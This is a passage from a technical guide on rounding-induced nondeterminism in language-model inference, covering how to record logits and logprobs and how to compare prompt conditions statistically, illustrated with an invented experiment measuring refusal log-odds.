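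They also describe the projection as amplifying the error fivefold, because the distance between the two runs' vectors rises from 0.92 before it to 4.63 after it. But the logit vector is much longer, and the difference relative to vector length falls from 1.05% to 0.50%. All of these results fit a more modest account, in which errors build up over the layers and the projection's coarse rounding then turns near-ties into exact ties or gaps of a full step. Recomputing the projection in FP32 removes the coarse rounding but leaves the earlier errors.

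Zhu and colleagues traced those earlier errors by feeding the same tokens through a 16-bit run and an FP32 run. They divided the error in each layer into new rounding, errors in the keys and values of earlier tokens, and errors carried over from the previous layer. From the main kernels' machine instructions, they found that most of the arithmetic already uses FP32. Most new error therefore enters when a kernel rounds its result to 16 bits for the next kernel. Attention is the notable exception. Some layers contributed much more error than others, and the mean squared error grew exponentially with depth.

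By contrast, Du and colleagues describe the growth in TinyLlama as roughly linear. Squaring a linearly growing distance doesn't make its growth exponential, so the two descriptions conflict unless the models behave differently. Part of the growth may come from the hidden vectors getting longer with depth. In TinyLlama, the absolute difference grew more than 400-fold from the first layer to the last, but the difference relative to the vectors' length rose only from 0.39% to about 1%.

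The two groups also seem to recommend opposite remedies. Du and colleagues report that extending the FP32 recomputation from the projection to the final rescaling reduced the share of identical texts from 63% to 44%. Zhu and colleagues argue that most layers need higher precision. On medical exam questions, they found that the share of changed answers stayed low until the error in the final hidden state reached a threshold, then rose sharply. Even 1% of BF16's mean squared error was above that threshold.

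Reducing the squared error to 1% of its BF16 value requires errors one tenth as large. FP16's rounding errors are an eighth as large as BF16's, which would reduce the squared error only to about 1.6%. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' results, in which FP16 reduced divergence but did not eliminate it. The threshold is an average over questions, so the answer to a question with a tiny margin can change below it, while the answer to one with a large margin can stay the same well above it.

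The recommendations are compatible because they serve different goals. Recomputing only the projection repairs some flips with little extra compute. When Du and colleagues did all of the model's arithmetic in FP32, 88% of the texts were identical, many more than with the projection alone. The remaining differences came from the stored weights, which they had already rounded to BF16 for one run and FP16 for the other. Zhu and colleagues use 16-bit hardware to approximate FP32 in most of the network. They report that each token then takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long, compared with 4.2 to 13.1 times as long in full FP32.

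### Does rounding make language models chaotic?

Islam and colleagues describe three ways in which a model responds to a small change in its input, depending on the size of the change:

- **Constant.** The smallest changes disappear in rounding, and the final hidden state is the same to the last bit.
- **Chaotic.** Slightly larger changes survive and alter the rounding in later operations. The final hidden state then jumps by an amount that depends little on the direction of the original change.
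- **Signal-dominated.** Still larger changes outweigh the rounding errors, and their effect depends on their direction, as it would in exact arithmetic.

One experiment tested 4,096 input directions in Llama-3.1-8B, using FP32. In exact arithmetic, the final hidden state would move 615 times as far as the input in the most sensitive direction and hardly at all in the least sensitive. But in every direction, the final hidden state stayed constant only for input changes up to about 10⁻¹⁰. Repeating the experiment in BF16 and in a 64-bit format shifted the boundaries between the three regimes, but all three regimes remained.

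This may explain why, in Wu and Xu's BF16 runs, a new engine or batch size changed the logits about as much as switching from FP32 to BF16 did. The eventual size of a difference that survives may depend more on the number format than on its cause.

Islam and colleagues report average amplification factors in the millions, but these overstate the risk to the text because they divide a jump in the hidden state by an extremely small step in the input. The largest total movement in the hidden state was only 0.0001 to 0.015 across the two models and two sets of prompts, and most steps caused no change at all. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average margin and the smallest margin during the test matched to four decimal places, at 0.62 on one set of prompts and 0.98 on the other. Disturbances this small would affect the text only at an extremely close choice.

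Islam and colleagues also suggest that numerical instability explains published failure rates of 23% and 31% in systems where several AI agents work together. They did not run such systems, so their experiments don't support that claim.

In dynamical systems theory, a system is chaotic if two nearby starting points separate roughly as

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) × exp(λt),

where δ(t) is the distance between them after t steps. The growth rate λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. For a language model, a step could be a layer or a generated token. Islam and colleagues looked at growth through the layers, whereas Jaca and colleagues followed the hidden state from one generated token to the next.

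Jaca and colleagues found that their runs separated in irregular jumps, which is what token flips would produce. While both runs generate the same tokens, each step starts from the same embedding in both. After a flip, the runs process different words, so the distance between their hidden states reflects the different text and no longer measures how a rounding error grows. Jaca and colleagues also calculated how each part of a layer responds to a small change. Attention and the MLP tended to enlarge it, while normalisation and the residual connections counteracted the growth.

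Jones's loop skips choosing a single token, the step that normally discards small differences. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one vector and computes the next-token probabilities. The program averages all token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, and feeds the average back in place of the vector. Depending on the temperature and on a steering vector added to a middle layer, the loop either settles into a repeating cycle of text or behaves chaotically.

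Jones ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in a 64-bit format and changed only how requests were grouped into batches. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Higher precision only delays when chaotic loops diverge. For example, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1 per step, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ would reach 1 after about 370 steps.

These figures do not apply to ordinary generation. Jones points out that a growing context makes it a different system. But his formula for the loop's sensitivity helps to connect chaos with the margin:

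sensitivity = (1/T) × (covariance of token embeddings) × (sensitivity of the network).

The covariance measures how widely the embeddings of the likely next tokens are spread. If one token's logit is well above the others, its probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls, and the covariance vanishes faster than 1/T grows, so the loop passes on almost none of a small difference. If two tokens are nearly tied, the covariance remains and the sensitivity grows as 1/T. In the limit of zero temperature, the loop picks one token at each step, as greedy decoding does, and is sensitive to small differences only at near-ties.

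The chaos studies describe how the logit difference arises and how it can grow, while the margin determines whether it changes the greedy token, so the studies are consistent with the margin condition. They don't show that every rounding error must eventually change the text, since the text stays the same if the run never reaches a step where the top two logits are close enough for the difference to reverse their order.

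### What can be predicted

A researcher can use the margins in one run to identify the steps at risk, if they know roughly how far the change in set-up moves the logits. Du and colleagues' threshold of 0.001 caught about half of the first divergences between BF16 and FP16. The same threshold caught almost none when they compared BF16 with a version that computed only the final projection in FP8. They had to raise it to 0.25, which selected about 4% of the steps. All 100 TinyLlama texts then matched, but only 63 of the Qwen2.5-3B texts did, because some of the Qwen model's flips had larger margins.

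Prediction improves with logits from both runs. Du and colleagues predicted a flip whenever the top token's lead over the second changed between runs by more than the smaller of the two runs' margins. The rule was right at 88% of the steps they examined in TinyLlama and 89% in Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 63% and 55% for always guessing the more common outcome. Because the rule needs the second run's logits, it can explain a flip but cannot forecast one from the original run.

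In the recomputation test with TinyLlama, correcting only the top two logits gave the same share of identical texts as correcting the whole vocabulary, so when the chosen token changes, the token with the second-highest logit almost always replaces it. Digits were eight times as common among the changed tokens as expected, which matters for experiments with numerical answers.

Predicting which of the two tokens will be chosen is much harder. The result is fixed once the hardware, software, batch and input are fixed, but in practice the only way to find it is to run that exact computation. Islam and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of "The capital of France is" until the top two logits were nearly equal, then varied them over a grid with steps of 10⁻¹⁰. The top token differed between about 16% of neighbouring grid points, and one plane was divided into 861 separate regions, each with a single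 top token. Knowing the top token at one point was therefore little help in predicting it slightly further away.

It is also hard to predict from the margin how a flip will affect the rest of the answer. The two tokens may begin different wordings of the same solution, or one may be a wrong digit that makes the calculation wrong. Qwen2.5-3B's programs nearly always had the same test results in both formats, but almost a fifth of its school mathematics answers changed between right and wrong. To find out what depends on a particular near-tie, a researcher can force the model to choose the runner-up at that step and let it finish the answer.

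## What to record alongside the text

A researcher needs the scores behind each token to find near-ties or measure a shift in log-odds, but serving software usually discards them unless she requests them. vLLM does not return logprobs by default. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* describes two options that make the company's engine return logits, one for the prompt and one for the generated text, and both are also off by default. She therefore has to choose what to save before the run or recompute it later.

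### From one number per token to the whole vocabulary

The smallest useful record is the logprob of each chosen token. If two runs produced the same text, these logprobs show which run gave it more probability. When the chosen token's probability p is above one half, its logprob also sets a minimum for the margin, because no other token can have more than 1 − p. A token with probability 0.90 leads by at least ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2. Below one half, the margin could be almost anything. If the chosen token has probability 0.45, the second most likely token might have 0.44, for a margin of 0.02, or 0.01, for a margin of 3.8.

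Researchers can learn more from chosen-token logprobs when the text is sampled than when it is decoded greedily. Wu and Xu show that the logprobs of sampled tokens under two configurations are enough to estimate the KL divergence between them. This doesn't work with greedy tokens, because they aren't random draws from the distribution.

Saving the two largest logprobs at each step gives the margin. At T = 1, each logprob is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token, so the gap between two logprobs equals the gap between their logits. The margin measures how close each step came to choosing a different token, but it doesn't identify that token. Suppose `escalate_case` and `deny_request` swapped logits in the support agent example. The chosen token would still have probability 0.637 and the margin would still be 1.15, but the second choice would now be `deny_request`, and the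 total variation between the original and swapped distributions would be 0.18. Saving the token IDs with the two logprobs would reveal the swap.

A top-20 list shows the main alternatives at each step and how much probability is left for the rest of the vocabulary, which limits how much the unlisted tokens can differ between runs. If both runs list the same 20 tokens, with 0.02 left over in one run and 0.03 in the other, the missing tokens make the total variation uncertain by at most 0.02. But the list would not include the first token of a refusal whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a hundredfold increase that could matter across millions of users.

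If the experiment has fixed answers, the researcher can request their logprobs by token number, whatever their rank. vLLM accepts up to 128 such tokens. The logprobs give the log-odds between the answers, but these can stay the same when probability moves away from all of them. "Yes" at 0.60 and "No" at 0.30 have the same log-odds as "Yes" at 0.02 and "No" at 0.01, yet in the second case the model would almost always begin with something else, perhaps "It depends". The researcher should therefore report the answers' combined probability as well. Recording the top 20 tokens too may take a second request because, according to the code for vLLM's sampler (the part of the engine that picks tokens), a request for both the top 20 and named tokens returns only the named tokens and the chosen one.

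Full logits can be used to compute anything about the next-token distribution at the saved positions, including the span and the probabilities at other temperatures. They don't show which layer produced a difference, and they omit information in the hidden states that would affect only a later question. Selected activations can help with both, but only at the saved layers and positions.

### How much space each record takes

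An experiment with 500 prompts and 300 generated tokens per prompt has 150,000 token positions. The table uses four bytes for each FP32 number or token ID and two for each BF16 number. The full logits are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of 152,064. The activations are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

| Record | Bytes per position | Positions | Total |
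|---|---|---|---|
| Four answer options, at the first answer token | 16 | 500 | 8 kB |
| Chosen-token logprob | 4 | 150,000 | 0.6 MB |
| Top 2 logprobs with token numbers | 16 | 150,000 | 2.4 MB |
| Top 20 logprobs with token numbers | 160 | 150,000 | 24 MB |
| Full logits in FP32, at the first answer token | 608,256 | 500 | 304 MB |
| Full logits in FP32 | 608,256 | 150,000 | 91 GB |
| Final vector in BF16 | 8,192 | 150,000 | 1.2 GB |
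| One vector per layer in BF16, at one position per prompt | 262,144 | 500 | 131 MB |
| One vector per layer in BF16 | 262,144 | 150,000 | 39 GB |

The top 20 logprobs take about 1/3,800 of the space of the full logits, so there is little reason not to save them at every step. Full logits are also practical to save if the researcher needs them only for the first token of each answer. Wu and Xu saved them for 500 answers in a 64-bit format, which takes about 600 MB.

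If the engine computed the full logits in BF16, storing them in BF16 instead of FP32 halves their size to 46 GB without losing information. For Llama-3.1-8B, saving the final vectors takes 1.2 GB, while saving the full logits in FP32 takes about 77 GB.

These totals assume a compact binary file. A text format such as JSON that repeats the field names and spells out each token might use 70 bytes per entry instead of 8, turning 24 MB into about 210 MB. Requesting more logprobs also takes longer. According to an apparently automated answer on vLLM's forum, *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, the default limit is 20 per token and running time grows almost in proportion to the number requested.

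### Raw and processed values

A decoder often changes the logits before it picks a token, so the saved values depend on when the software copies them. In a greedy run, vLLM works in this order:

1. Copy the raw logits or logprobs, if the researcher asked for raw values.
2. Convert the logits to FP32.
3. Set the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity.
4. Apply any minimum length and any bias the user has given to particular tokens.
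5. Apply penalties for repeated tokens.
6. Pick the token with the largest remaining logit.
7. Copy the processed logits or logprobs, if the researcher asked for those instead.

vLLM's `--logprobs-mode` setting controls whether the output contains logits or logprobs, and whether they are raw or processed. According to vLLM, its current engine, V1, returns raw logprobs by default. The older V0 engine returned values after penalties and temperature scaling, so the same field can hold different quantities in files from different versions.

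Raw values are better for measuring how a prompt affects the model, because some processing depends on the prompt. For example, vLLM's repetition penalty applies to every token that has appeared in the prompt or the answer. Suppose a researcher adds a sentence that contains the token "No", whose logit is 4.5. A penalty of 1.1 divides positive logits by 1.1, which lowers this one to 4.1. The processed log-odds would move towards "Yes" even if the sentence had no effect on the model.

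Processed values are still useful for explaining why the decoder chose a token. If a greedy run records raw logprobs and the chosen token isn't ranked first, either the top two tokens were tied or a processing step changed the order before the decoder chose.

Other tools record the values at different stages. The `generate` function in Hugging Face Transformers returns unprocessed values through `output_logits` and processed ones through `output_scores`. The lm-evaluation-harness, Biderman and colleagues' library for running benchmarks, scores each multiple-choice answer by the sum of its tokens' logprobs. Its `--log_samples` flag saves that sum but not the values for individual tokens. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, logs whatever logprobs the model's provider returns, so the stage depends on the provider.

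Options like these change between versions, but a researcher can test whether the saved values are raw or processed on any tool that lets the user ban a token. The researcher runs a prompt, bans the first token generated and runs the prompt again. If the values are raw, the banned token's logprob stays the same apart from rounding. If they are processed, it drops to minus infinity or disappears from the list.

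### Forced replay

A researcher who saved only the text can still compute the logits if she has access to the model. She appends the answer's tokens to the prompt's, runs the sequence through the model and reads the logits at the position before each answer token. In vLLM, she can send this sequence as a prompt and set `prompt_logprobs` to the number of values she wants per token. This method can also score an answer the model never wrote.

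Anyone comparing the runs needs the original token IDs, because retokenizing the text can split it differently. Positions are also easy to misalign, since the logits at one position are for the token at the next.

As mentioned earlier, a single pass can also round differently from token-by-token generation, so the replay may rank a different token first at a near-tie. In the vLLM forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user found relative differences of up to 1% in FP32 between logprobs from vLLM generation and those from a single pass in Transformers. The user suspected either the single pass or the different kernels, but the comparison changed both, so it can't show which was responsible.

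The researcher can measure how much replay alone changes the values on her own system by saving the logprobs for a few dozen answers during generation, replaying those answers, and comparing the two sets of logprobs. When she compares two conditions, she should replay both on the same set-up instead of comparing original logits with replayed ones.

The development version of vLLM can reduce the mismatch with an option called `trace_decode_token_ids`, which makes the engine generate a fixed sequence one token at a time while still computing the real logprobs. vLLM's documentation for a numbered release does not list this option. The batch can still affect the rounding when the option is used.

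vLLM's batch-invariant mode removes that effect, and the project also tests whether one-pass and token-by-token results agree. However, vLLM excludes at least one model, a small Granite model from IBM, from that test. Even two different programs can match exactly. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes bit-identical results between vLLM and TorchTitan, a training library, but the training run took 2.4 times as long.

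### Recording errors

Most recording errors leave a visible sign in the file.

| Error | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tool saved values after temperature scaling | The chosen token has probability exactly 1 at nearly every step | Save raw values |
| The tool saved values after masking | Some logprobs are minus infinity, and the allowed tokens add up to exactly 1 | Save raw values |
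| An answer fell outside the top k | Its value is blank or zero, perhaps more often in one condition | Request it by token number |
| One answer has several spellings | The listed answers add up to much less than 1 | Save all spellings and add their probabilities |
| The file contains rounded values | Differences are all multiples of 0.01, or many probabilities are exactly 0 or 1 | Save logprobs in FP32 |
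| The logprobs came from a second request | Some recorded tokens don't match the text | Get both from one request |
| The positions are shifted by one | The text's own tokens have very low probabilities throughout | Match each token to the logits before it |

**Probabilities of exactly 1.** Some programs replace a temperature of zero with a tiny number, such as 0.00001. If they divide the logits by it before computing the recorded probabilities, a margin of 1.15 between the top two tokens becomes 115,000, and the runner-up's probability becomes zero. A single probability of 1 doesn't prove that this happened, because FP32 also rounds the top token's probability to 1 when all the other tokens together have less than about 0.00000006. In that case, the runner-up still has an ordinary logprob, such as −18, and less certain steps have probabilities below 1.

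Masking can also produce a probability of exactly 1, when the decoder allows only one token. If it allows only "Yes" and "No", their processed probabilities add up to 1, even if the model would otherwise have been more likely to answer "It depends".

**Missing answers.** An answer outside the top 20 tokens has a logprob no higher than that of the twentieth token, but its probability isn't zero. If "Yes" has a logprob of −0.05 and the twentieth token has −9, then the log-odds of "Yes" against a missing "No" are at least 8.95. Dropping such prompts would bias the results, because they are the ones where the model most strongly favoured one answer.

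"Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space before it are usually different tokens, so a researcher needs to save the probability of each. If "Yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.35 between two conditions while "yes" rises from 0 to 0.25, a researcher who saved only "Yes" would report a large drop, though only the capitalisation had changed. To get the total for the answer, she has to add the spellings' probabilities, not their logprobs. White space can split the probability too. In a sample listing in *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, from the chip company FuriosaAI, the two most likely tokens at one position are a single line break, at 14%, and a double one, at 10%.

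Scoring an answer of several tokens, such as "Volvo Buses", requires summing the logprobs of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The first token's probability alone would also include every other answer that begins with "Volvo".

**Rounded values.** If a file stores probabilities to two decimal places, 0.996 and 0.99995 both become 1.00, although their log-odds are 5.5 and 9.9. Rounding in the file produces multiples of 0.01 or another decimal step, whereas rounding to BF16 inside the model produces margins in multiples of 0.125 for logits between 16 and 32.

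*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a tool for reading two models' answers side by side. When the user turns on its probability display, the tool sends the prompt to the model again and requests logprobs. The new response may differ from the one the user was reading, especially if the answer was sampled or the load on a hosted model has changed. Even if the text matches, the probabilities come from the second run.

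### The minimum record of a run

The names of the model and benchmark are not enough to repeat an experiment, and omitting small details can make its result impossible to interpret. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with two common prompt styles. One style scored the text of each answer, while the other listed the answers by letter and scored the letters. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the first and 72.4% with the second, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%. Biderman and colleagues also cite a comparison in which three programs for running the same benchmark, MMLU, gave very different scores and ranked the models differently.

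| What to record | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact revision or a hash of the weights, plus any adapter |
| Tokens | The token numbers of the full prompt and the answer |
| Software | Versions of the engine, PyTorch and the GPU libraries, and the attention implementation |
| Number format | Formats of the weights, the arithmetic, and the stored keys and values |
| Hardware | GPU type and number of GPUs |
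| Batching | Batch size, whether batch invariance was on, and whether the server reused earlier prompts |
| Decoding | Temperature, penalties, biases, banned tokens, length limit and stop conditions |
| Saved values | Raw or processed, logits or logprobs, from the original run or a replay |

The token numbers matter because the model doesn't receive exactly the prompt a researcher types. A chat template adds markers and sometimes text, such as a default system message or the current date, so the same script can send different tokens on different days. In FuriosaAI's interface, the `return_token_ids` option returns the prompt's token numbers with the answer. Decoding settings should include the defaults, since an engine may read a penalty from the model's configuration file even if the researcher never set one.

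Even with a complete record, a rerun may not reproduce the same logits. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a researcher running a local batch job can either make scheduling deterministic by setting `VLLM_ENABLE_V1_MULTIPROCESSING` to 0 or turn on batch invariance. On a live server, only batch invariance is available. With either setting, vLLM guarantees the same results only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

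Wu and Xu also recommend recording the size and shape of each request and running a replay test, which sends the same inputs in the same batches and compares the logits. If a researcher includes a few dozen prompts and their logits with her results, anyone repeating the experiment can run those prompts first to check whether the new installation produces the same logits.

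## How to compare two experimental conditions

Saved logprobs let a researcher measure the effect of a change to the prompt, as long as she compares like with like. The comparison has five steps:

1. Fix the question and choose the tokens that count as each answer.
2. Run each condition several times to find out how much the results vary when the prompt stays the same.
3. Compare logits only where both runs have the same preceding answer tokens.
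4. Subtract one condition from the other on each prompt, and test the differences.
5. Report the text and the logits together.

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a model becomes less likely to refuse requests when the prompt includes the sentence "The user is a licensed professional." She tests 200 requests that the model normally refuses. At temperature zero, the model answers all 200 with "Sorry, I can't help with that", with or without the added sentence.

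### Choosing the tokens that mark a refusal

She first needs a way to read a refusal from the next-token probabilities. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the tokens that most often open a model's refusals. If the total is P, the score is

log(P / (1 − P)),

the log-odds of refusing, measured at the first token of the answer. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the same score because it picks up small changes that a refusal rate misses. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) instead compares eight tokens that suggest refusal, such as "Sorry" and "unable", with eight that suggest compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step". That score ignores every token on neither list, so it would miss a shift towards asking the user a question.

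An opening token is useful only if it distinguishes refusals from other answers in the model under test. For example, "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I recommend". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked this on eight to ten generated answers per prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, "I" opened most refusals and almost no other answers.

The logprob of a longer opening can still be a weak predictor of refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the logprob of "I can't", which began about 88% of the refusals among 11,000 labelled answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But when a refused prompt was compared with an answered one, the refused prompt had the higher logprob only about 76% of the time. *My Answer is C* (2024) similarly reports that first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions often disagreed with the answer the model went on to write, and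 warns that they are especially unreliable on sensitive topics, where refusals are likely.

The researcher should therefore sample some answers in both conditions, label each by hand as a refusal or not, and count the words they begin with. In the invented experiment, she finds that refusals begin with "Sorry" and that almost no other answers do. If the log-odds of refusing are above zero, "Sorry" has more than half the probability, so greedy decoding must choose it.

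This guarantee does not hold if several tokens count as refusals. Suppose the refusal tokens "Sorry" and "I" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, and "Sure" has 0.45. The log-odds of refusing are ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2, but the greedy answer begins with "Sure".

### Answers of several tokens

If no single token marks the answer, a researcher can score whole phrases. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a list of standard refusals. It notes that this total favours short phrases, because each extra token can only lower a phrase's probability. To compare languages, it uses the highest average logprob per token among the refusals as the score.

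A researcher who scores the same phrase under both prompts doesn't need to divide the score by the phrase's length, because the length is the same in both cases. But if she adds up the probabilities of several refusal phrases, none of them should be the beginning of another. The probability of "I can't" already includes every answer that begins "I can't help", so adding the two would count some refusals twice.

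Comparing the logprob of a fixed phrase under both conditions can reveal a change even if the model never writes the phrase. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) measured the logprob of one seven-token refusal under 658 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. None of the rewritten prompts produced a detected refusal in the text, but the refusal's logprob was higher with the rewritten prompt in 99.7% of the pairs.

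### The repeat-run baseline

A difference between single runs of two conditions might have nothing to do with the prompt. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes sending the same query several times and sometimes getting the same response with different token probabilities. The repeat-run baseline is the spread of results from rerunning an unchanged condition under ordinary serving variation.

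Repeats on an idle machine can make this spread look like zero. Wu and Xu got identical logits when they reran one configuration, but different logits when they changed only the batch size. The repeats should therefore vary whatever might differ between the real runs, such as the load or the server.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses repeats to test the measurement. He fine-tuned two small models on good or harmful advice to see whether they became more self-interested or more willing to carry out harmful requests. Each version answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, as expected by chance. However, the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server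 instances.

To keep differences between servers or batch sizes from looking like an effect of the prompt, the researcher can alternate the two conditions on one server, using batches of the same size. She should also repeat both conditions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) explains that when several comparisons share one reference run, a poor reference answer makes every alternative look better. In a pilot with one reference answer per prompt, this effect produced a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different alternatives. Averaging two reference answers reduced the correlation to 0.12.

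On a batch-invariant server, all repeats are identical, but rounding can still affect the two prompts differently. The researcher can add neutral sentences of similar length, such as "The user is writing on a Tuesday." The spread of their effects shows how much adding words that should not matter moves the log-odds. This control is useful on an ordinary server too, because any extra sentence might make refusal less likely. Kaplan used a similar control, comparing models trained on harmful advice with one trained on the same amount of correct advice.

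In the invented experiment, the researcher runs each condition five times under different loads. Between two runs of the same condition, the change in a single prompt's log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average over all 200 prompts never changes by more than 0.03.

### Matching the positions

Because the two prompts differ in length, the researcher counts positions from the start of the answer. The contexts of the two runs differ only in the change she made to the prompt, from the first answer token up to and including the position where the runs first choose different tokens.

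After the first token that differs between two runs, a comparison mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of the different words. Suppose one run writes "The tenant may leave" and the other writes "Yes, the tenant may leave". At the third token, the first run continues "The tenant" and gives "may" a probability of 0.9, while the second continues "Yes," and gives "the" a probability of 0.9. The total variation distance between their predictions is at least 0.8, even though the two answers agree.

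Stopping at the first divergence avoids this error but introduces another. Both runs chose the same token at every position she keeps except the last, so the kept positions may be the ones that the change affected least. Prompts that diverged early also contribute hardly any data.

She can repair the comparison by scoring one common continuation under both prompts with forced replay. If the continuation c has tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, the difference in its logprob is

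log P(c | B) − log P(c | A) = Σₜ [log P(cₜ | B, c₁…cₜ₋₁) − log P(cₜ | A, c₁…cₜ₋₁)],

where A is the original prompt and B the altered one. Both terms in each bracket have the same preceding answer tokens, so apart from rounding, only the prompt can make them differ. The same replay also gives the total variation and KL divergence at every position.

The greedy answer to prompt A consists of tokens that ranked first under A, so its logprob tends to fall under any other prompt. To avoid favouring one prompt, a researcher can score both greedy answers under both prompts. Suppose A's answer has a logprob of −3.0 under A and −4.2 under B, while B's answer has −4.0 under A and −3.9 under B. The log-odds of A's answer against B's then fall from 1.0 under A to −0.3 under B. The researcher could also score a standard text chosen in advance, such as a typical refusal.

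The experimenter should read the continuation before using it. Felicio discarded several reference texts because the models had fallen into loops. In one test, nearly all of the Gemma models' texts consisted mostly of repeated phrases. Altering the models changed far fewer tokens on these texts than on ordinary text, probably because a model in a loop gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step.

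### Testing the paired differences

The added sentence lowers the average log-odds of refusing from 3.0 to 1.0, so the average probability of refusing falls from about 95.3% to 73.1%. The greedy answers don't change, because the log-odds stay above zero on every prompt.

For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the log-odds without the sentence from the log-odds with it. The 200 differences have a mean of −2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the mean is

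0.2 / √200 = 0.014,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from −2.03 to −1.97. The shift is also more than 60 times the largest average difference between repeated runs.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise because it removes differences between prompts that affect both conditions equally. If the log-odds vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each condition, treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.03. Lowering that to 0.014 without pairing would take 4.5 times as many prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons of models can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can.

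She learns much less from the text. If 1.5% of requests like these changed their answer, she would still see no changes in a sample of 200 about 5% of the time, since 0.985²⁰⁰ = 0.049. Seeing no changes therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1.5%, and a sentence with no effect at all would have given the same result.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that temperature zero can also make average scores less precise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of giving the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If the score is that probability, its variance across questions is 1/12. Temperature zero rounds each score to 0 or 1, which raises the variance to 1/4, the same as for one sampled answer per question. An experimenter with only the temperature-zero text would therefore need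 three times as many questions to match the precision of scoring by probability.

Greedy decoding can also change the average. If the probabilities of the correct answer are spread evenly from one third to 1, their average is two thirds, but the greedy answer is right on three quarters of the questions.

### When the texts differ but the shift does not

In a second invented experiment, the researcher uses 200 borderline requests, on which the log-odds of refusing lie between −0.7 and 0.7, and adds the sentence "The user's name is Sam." The greedy output changes from a refusal to an answer on six requests and from an answer to a refusal on five. From the text alone, she might report that the user's name affects whether the model refuses on more than 5% of requests.

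But between 9 and 14 answers also change in the baseline, when she repeats the original prompts under other loads. In five paired runs, the sentence shifts the average log-odds by −0.02, 0.03, 0.00, 0.01 and 0.03, for a mean of 0.01. This is well within the 0.03 by which repeated runs differ, so the sentence has no detectable effect. The number of changed answers is what she would expect from rounding on such borderline requests.

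She shouldn't conclude that the name has no effect. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) shuffles sampled answers between the original and the altered prompt to see how large a difference chance would produce, and it notes that failing to find a difference this way doesn't show that the two distributions are identical.

She can, however, say how large an effect she might have missed. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The five average shifts give a 90% interval from −0.01 to 0.03, so the bound is ±0.03. Whether that is small enough depends on her question, so she should decide in advance what size of shift would matter.

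### Prompts that are not independent

All these standard errors assume that each prompt provides separate evidence. Suppose the 200 requests in the refusal experiment are really 40 requests in five wordings each. If the added sentence has a similar effect on every wording of a request, the five results largely repeat one another. With n prompts in groups of m, a standard deviation s, and a correlation r between shifts in the same group, the standard error becomes

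s × √((1 + (m − 1)r) / n).

The standard error is 0.014 with r = 0, as before, and 0.032 with r = 1, the same as for 40 prompts. The shift of −2.0 is still far too large to be chance, but with r = 1 a shift of −0.03 would be about one standard error instead of two. The text result is also weaker if the wordings of each request always behave alike, because she then has only 40 independent cases. Zero flips in 40 cases puts the upper limit on the flip rate at about 7% instead of 1.5%.

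Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. Kaplan asked each self-interest question in six paraphrases and estimated his intervals by resampling whole questions, which keeps the paraphrases together. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired comparisons that accounts for such groups.

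Repeated runs don't count as extra prompts either. Running 200 prompts five times each gives a better estimate for each prompt, but it doesn't provide 1,000 independent observations. Felicio's study had 802 altered models, but many were versions of the same model tested on the same text, so she treated the 54 combinations of model and text as the independent units.

### Shifts that cancel out

A mean near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Suppose a sentence raises the log-odds of refusing by 1.5 on half the prompts and lowers them by 1.5 on the other half. The mean shift is zero with a standard error of 0.11, so a test of the mean does not detect the effect. The effect is visible in the standard deviation of the shifts, which is 1.5, compared with 0.1 between repeated runs.

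The researcher should therefore test the mean shift and compare the spread of the shifts with the baseline. She can also divide the prompts into groups, such as medical and legal requests, and test each group. It's best to choose the groups before seeing the results, because some will show a large shift by chance if there are enough of them.

Kaplan's experiment shows both the value and the risk of doing this. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move, but two of the seven shifted clearly. He wrote new questions to retest those two. In the retest, the estimated drop on the self-interest questions was 12 percentage points instead of about 18.

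An average can also hide an effect that occurs on only a few prompts. For example, Wu and Xu's three BF16 configurations with fused attention noticeably shifted the logprobs on about a tenth of all prompts, but on 27% to 34% of prompts with margins below 0.5.

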